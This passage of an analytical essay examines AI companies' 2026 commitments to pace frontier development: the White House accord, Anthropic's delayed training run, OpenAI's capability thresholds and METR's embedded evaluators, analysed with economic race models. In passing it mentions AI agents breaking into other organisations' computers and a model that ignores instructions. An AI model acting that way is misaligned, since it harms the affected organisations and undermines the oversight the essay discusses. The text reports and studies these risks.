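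On 29 September the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists four promises: internal controls, a team that checks them, an independent outside auditor and a board committee to oversee all of this. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards. The accord isn't legally enforceable, and none of the four promises limits the speed of development. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the meeting but did not sign.

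On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed laws that would require risk assessments, outside tests and embedded evaluators, and would limit both AI's role in building its successors and the general pace of progress. It also proposed a 14-day waiting period. The same day, Anthropic announced that it had postponed the main training run of its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei said no safety incident had prompted the delay. The company had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others.

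A few hours later, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. It proposed two principles. The first was to limit how far AI surpasses people in intelligence, with limits that could change over time. The second was to require developers to show that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each of a series of capability thresholds.

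### What the steps cost and who can check them

| Step | Cost to the company's position | Response of rivals | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's September pause | Real, by its own account, but with no figure | OpenAI says it doesn't know whether other laboratories follow comparable standards | Mainly OpenAI's own statements |
| OpenAI's shelved model | Lost or postponed sales | No known agreement to do the same | Little |
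| Embedded evaluators | Staff time and some risk to trade secrets | OpenAI promised to match Anthropic | Evaluators' reports, with some redactions |
| White House accord | Little | Six companies signed together | Each company's own auditor |
| Anthropic's delayed training run | At least six weeks, partly recoverable | OpenAI answered with principles, not a delay of its own | Evaluators inside Anthropic could confirm it |
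| OpenAI's two principles | None until the limits exist | No common limits yet | Capability scores that OpenAI publishes itself |

OpenAI's pause and its shelved model are weaker evidence of restraint than their cost suggests. A company faces lawsuits and lost customers if its agents break into other organisations' computers, and it can't easily sell a model that ignores instructions. The ordinary incentives for care that Askell and colleagues describe would be enough to explain both decisions, even if OpenAI thought a wider disaster was impossible.

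The delay at Anthropic is better evidence, because the company says it acted before anything went wrong. Mathur reports that Amodei called six weeks substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. Six weeks would be half of a three-month lead. But UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that smaller experiments continue during the delay and will recover some of the lost time. Anthropic also used the time to fix security flaws and set up restricted computer clusters, which keep its secrets from competitors and protect the public from stolen models.

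If all the companies waited 14 days, their order would not change, but if only Anthropic waited, it would lose two weeks each time.

Amodei argues that rivals often match a careful company even without an agreement. When new employees chose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism but worries that applicants may praise a practice mainly to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead its rivals about how much recruits care. Practices that appeal to staff may also spread faster through recruiting than long delays, which set a company back more.

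The best-documented outside check is the access Anthropic gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks and incidents, but it can demand narrow redactions. METR may publicly object to a redaction without revealing the redacted material. Other evaluators have less access, and those at the lowest of Anthropic's three access levels need the company's approval to publish.

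Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, to protect their trade secrets. The companies also choose their reviewers. Jacob Krell, who works for a security firm, told Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He pointed out that banks get teams of resident examiners who draw on decades of practice. John Strand, who owns another security firm, welcomed the arrangement as the kind of oversight people had been asking for.

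Six people could probably notice whether a large training run had started, since it occupies many computers for weeks. They would find it harder to judge whether thousands of smaller experiments add up to the same progress. Pacing also requires rivals to learn what the six found soon enough to respond. A confidential finding, or one published a year later, would not shorten the delay in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

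The accord is harder to check. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it has no common auditor or testing method, so two companies could both pass their audits while meeting very different standards.

OpenAI proposes to base the thresholds mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts text (lower is better), and has decided to publish its own progress on it. Publishing gives rivals useful information, which puts OpenAI at some disadvantage. Perplexity scores are comparable only if companies test on the same text, and a model that has seen the text in training will score better. A low score also doesn't show what a model will do with its abilities. OpenAI therefore wants the criteria for passing the first threshold to focus on whether people can still monitor the model.

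### Suspicions about the slowdown

Amodei's proposals partly support critics who think government intervention would shield today's leading companies. Mandatory assessments and tests take a larger share of a small company's income than of a large one's, and regulators could block a release or even a training run.

Who benefits from a slowdown depends on its form. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, the leader loses its lead because it waits while the follower catches up. A limit on how fast every company may improve its models would preserve the gaps between them, which benefits the leader. Capability thresholds like OpenAI's would stop the leaders first. Amodei also asks for less protection than a company trying to shield itself might want. Mowshowitz quotes him opposing any weakening of companies' liability for harm and arguing that states should be free to go further than federal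 law.

China's Global Times accused Amodei of trying to protect a leading country. Alberto quotes its claim that he wanted to curb China's AI through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". Amodei wants to keep China behind during a slowdown. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he backs restrictions on chips and chipmaking equipment, as well as measures against distillation.

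Another suspicion, which Alberto mentions without adopting, is that the September essay was a marketing ploy before Anthropic's initial public offering. A warning that AI is becoming extremely powerful also advertises the company that makes it. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion, UA.News reports. The second essay appeared 11 days later, when Anthropic already had the money and news of a postponed product could only worry its new shareholders. But the training run had been due in November, so the company may have decided on the delay before the sale and announced it afterwards. The timing is therefore consistent with both a sincere warning and a sales effort.

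The remaining criticism is that most of the promises are cheap talk, the economists' term for non-binding statements that the speaker gives up nothing to make. Altman himself called the limits on superintelligence a "high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms of the White House event as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

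Cheap talk can still help when there are two equilibria, because each firm wants to pace if it expects the other to. In the invented example, though, a firm that intends to race also gains if its rival paces, since its profits then grow by 20% instead of 10%, so it would call for pacing just as a sincere firm would. Costly delays and outside checks are more convincing because a firm that meant to race would find them harder to accept.

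Mowshowitz criticises the slowdown from the other side. In his view, Anthropic races towards superintelligence so that it can lead its rivals towards better safety, which draws them into the race for superintelligence as well as the race for safety. He also thinks that even Anthropic's own safety standards are far too low. Amodei concedes that a company can raise its rivals' standards without being in the lead, although it has less influence. He rejects a complete halt because it would let authoritarian states build powerful AI first and would give up great benefits. He also believes that companies can build AI safely, and says that Anthropic would stop if it concluded otherwise.

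### Greater danger or weaker rivalry

In the race models, close rivals can slow down together if they come to see more danger. In the earlier example with a prize of 10 and an enmity of 0.3, doubling the loss from a disaster, from 10 to 20, lowers enmity to 0.2. Under public information, a leader with an advantage of 0.1 then raises its safety level from 0.33 to 0.5. Fudenberg and Koh's model allows a larger change, because a rise in the hazard can move firms from the region where they can only race to one where they can pace.

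Amodei's account fits this explanation. He thinks the pause that others proposed in 2023 made little sense, because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. By 2026 he saw more danger and a better use for the time a slowdown would provide. In Fudenberg and Koh's terms, the hazard had risen and a slowdown would let the safety threshold catch up faster. Their model leaves out part of his argument, as well as Anthropic's transfer of staff to safety work, because its threshold rises at a fixed rate whatever the firms do.

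Anthropic's record allows a rough comparison over time. In February 2026 it gave up its pledge to pause, citing its rivals. By November it was delaying a training run without waiting for them. Greater perceived danger can explain the change, but so can the share sale, which made a delay easier to afford, and the many security flaws that the company had found in its own systems. Weaker competition can't easily explain it, because the leading companies were still only months apart.

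The companies behave most like firms in the middle region, which would rather slow down together but are afraid to do so alone. OpenAI complains that it makes decisions about safety without knowing its rivals' standards, and both companies want common rules. But the steps so far are small enough that a company in the low-hazard region might also take them for the sake of its reputation, then return to full speed.

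Fudenberg and Koh's model has only two firms. With more firms, any that could overtake the others would have to join the slowdown, because a single firm racing above the threshold exposes all of them to disaster. Amodei hopes that slowing down might gain a year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability. Mathur reports that Amodei puts the gap between American and Chinese models at six to 12 months, so American companies acting alone could not gain that much time without losing their lead, unless export controls widened it. Amodei's plan depends on either export controls, which China opposes, or an agreement with China.

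Anthropic has said it will extend its delay if it isn't satisfied with its security by January, according to UA.News. A rival may have moved ahead by then. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that has fallen behind races until it catches up, because only the leader's capability creates danger. If Anthropic kept waiting after falling behind, neither fear for its profits nor the hope of restraining its rival would explain the delay.
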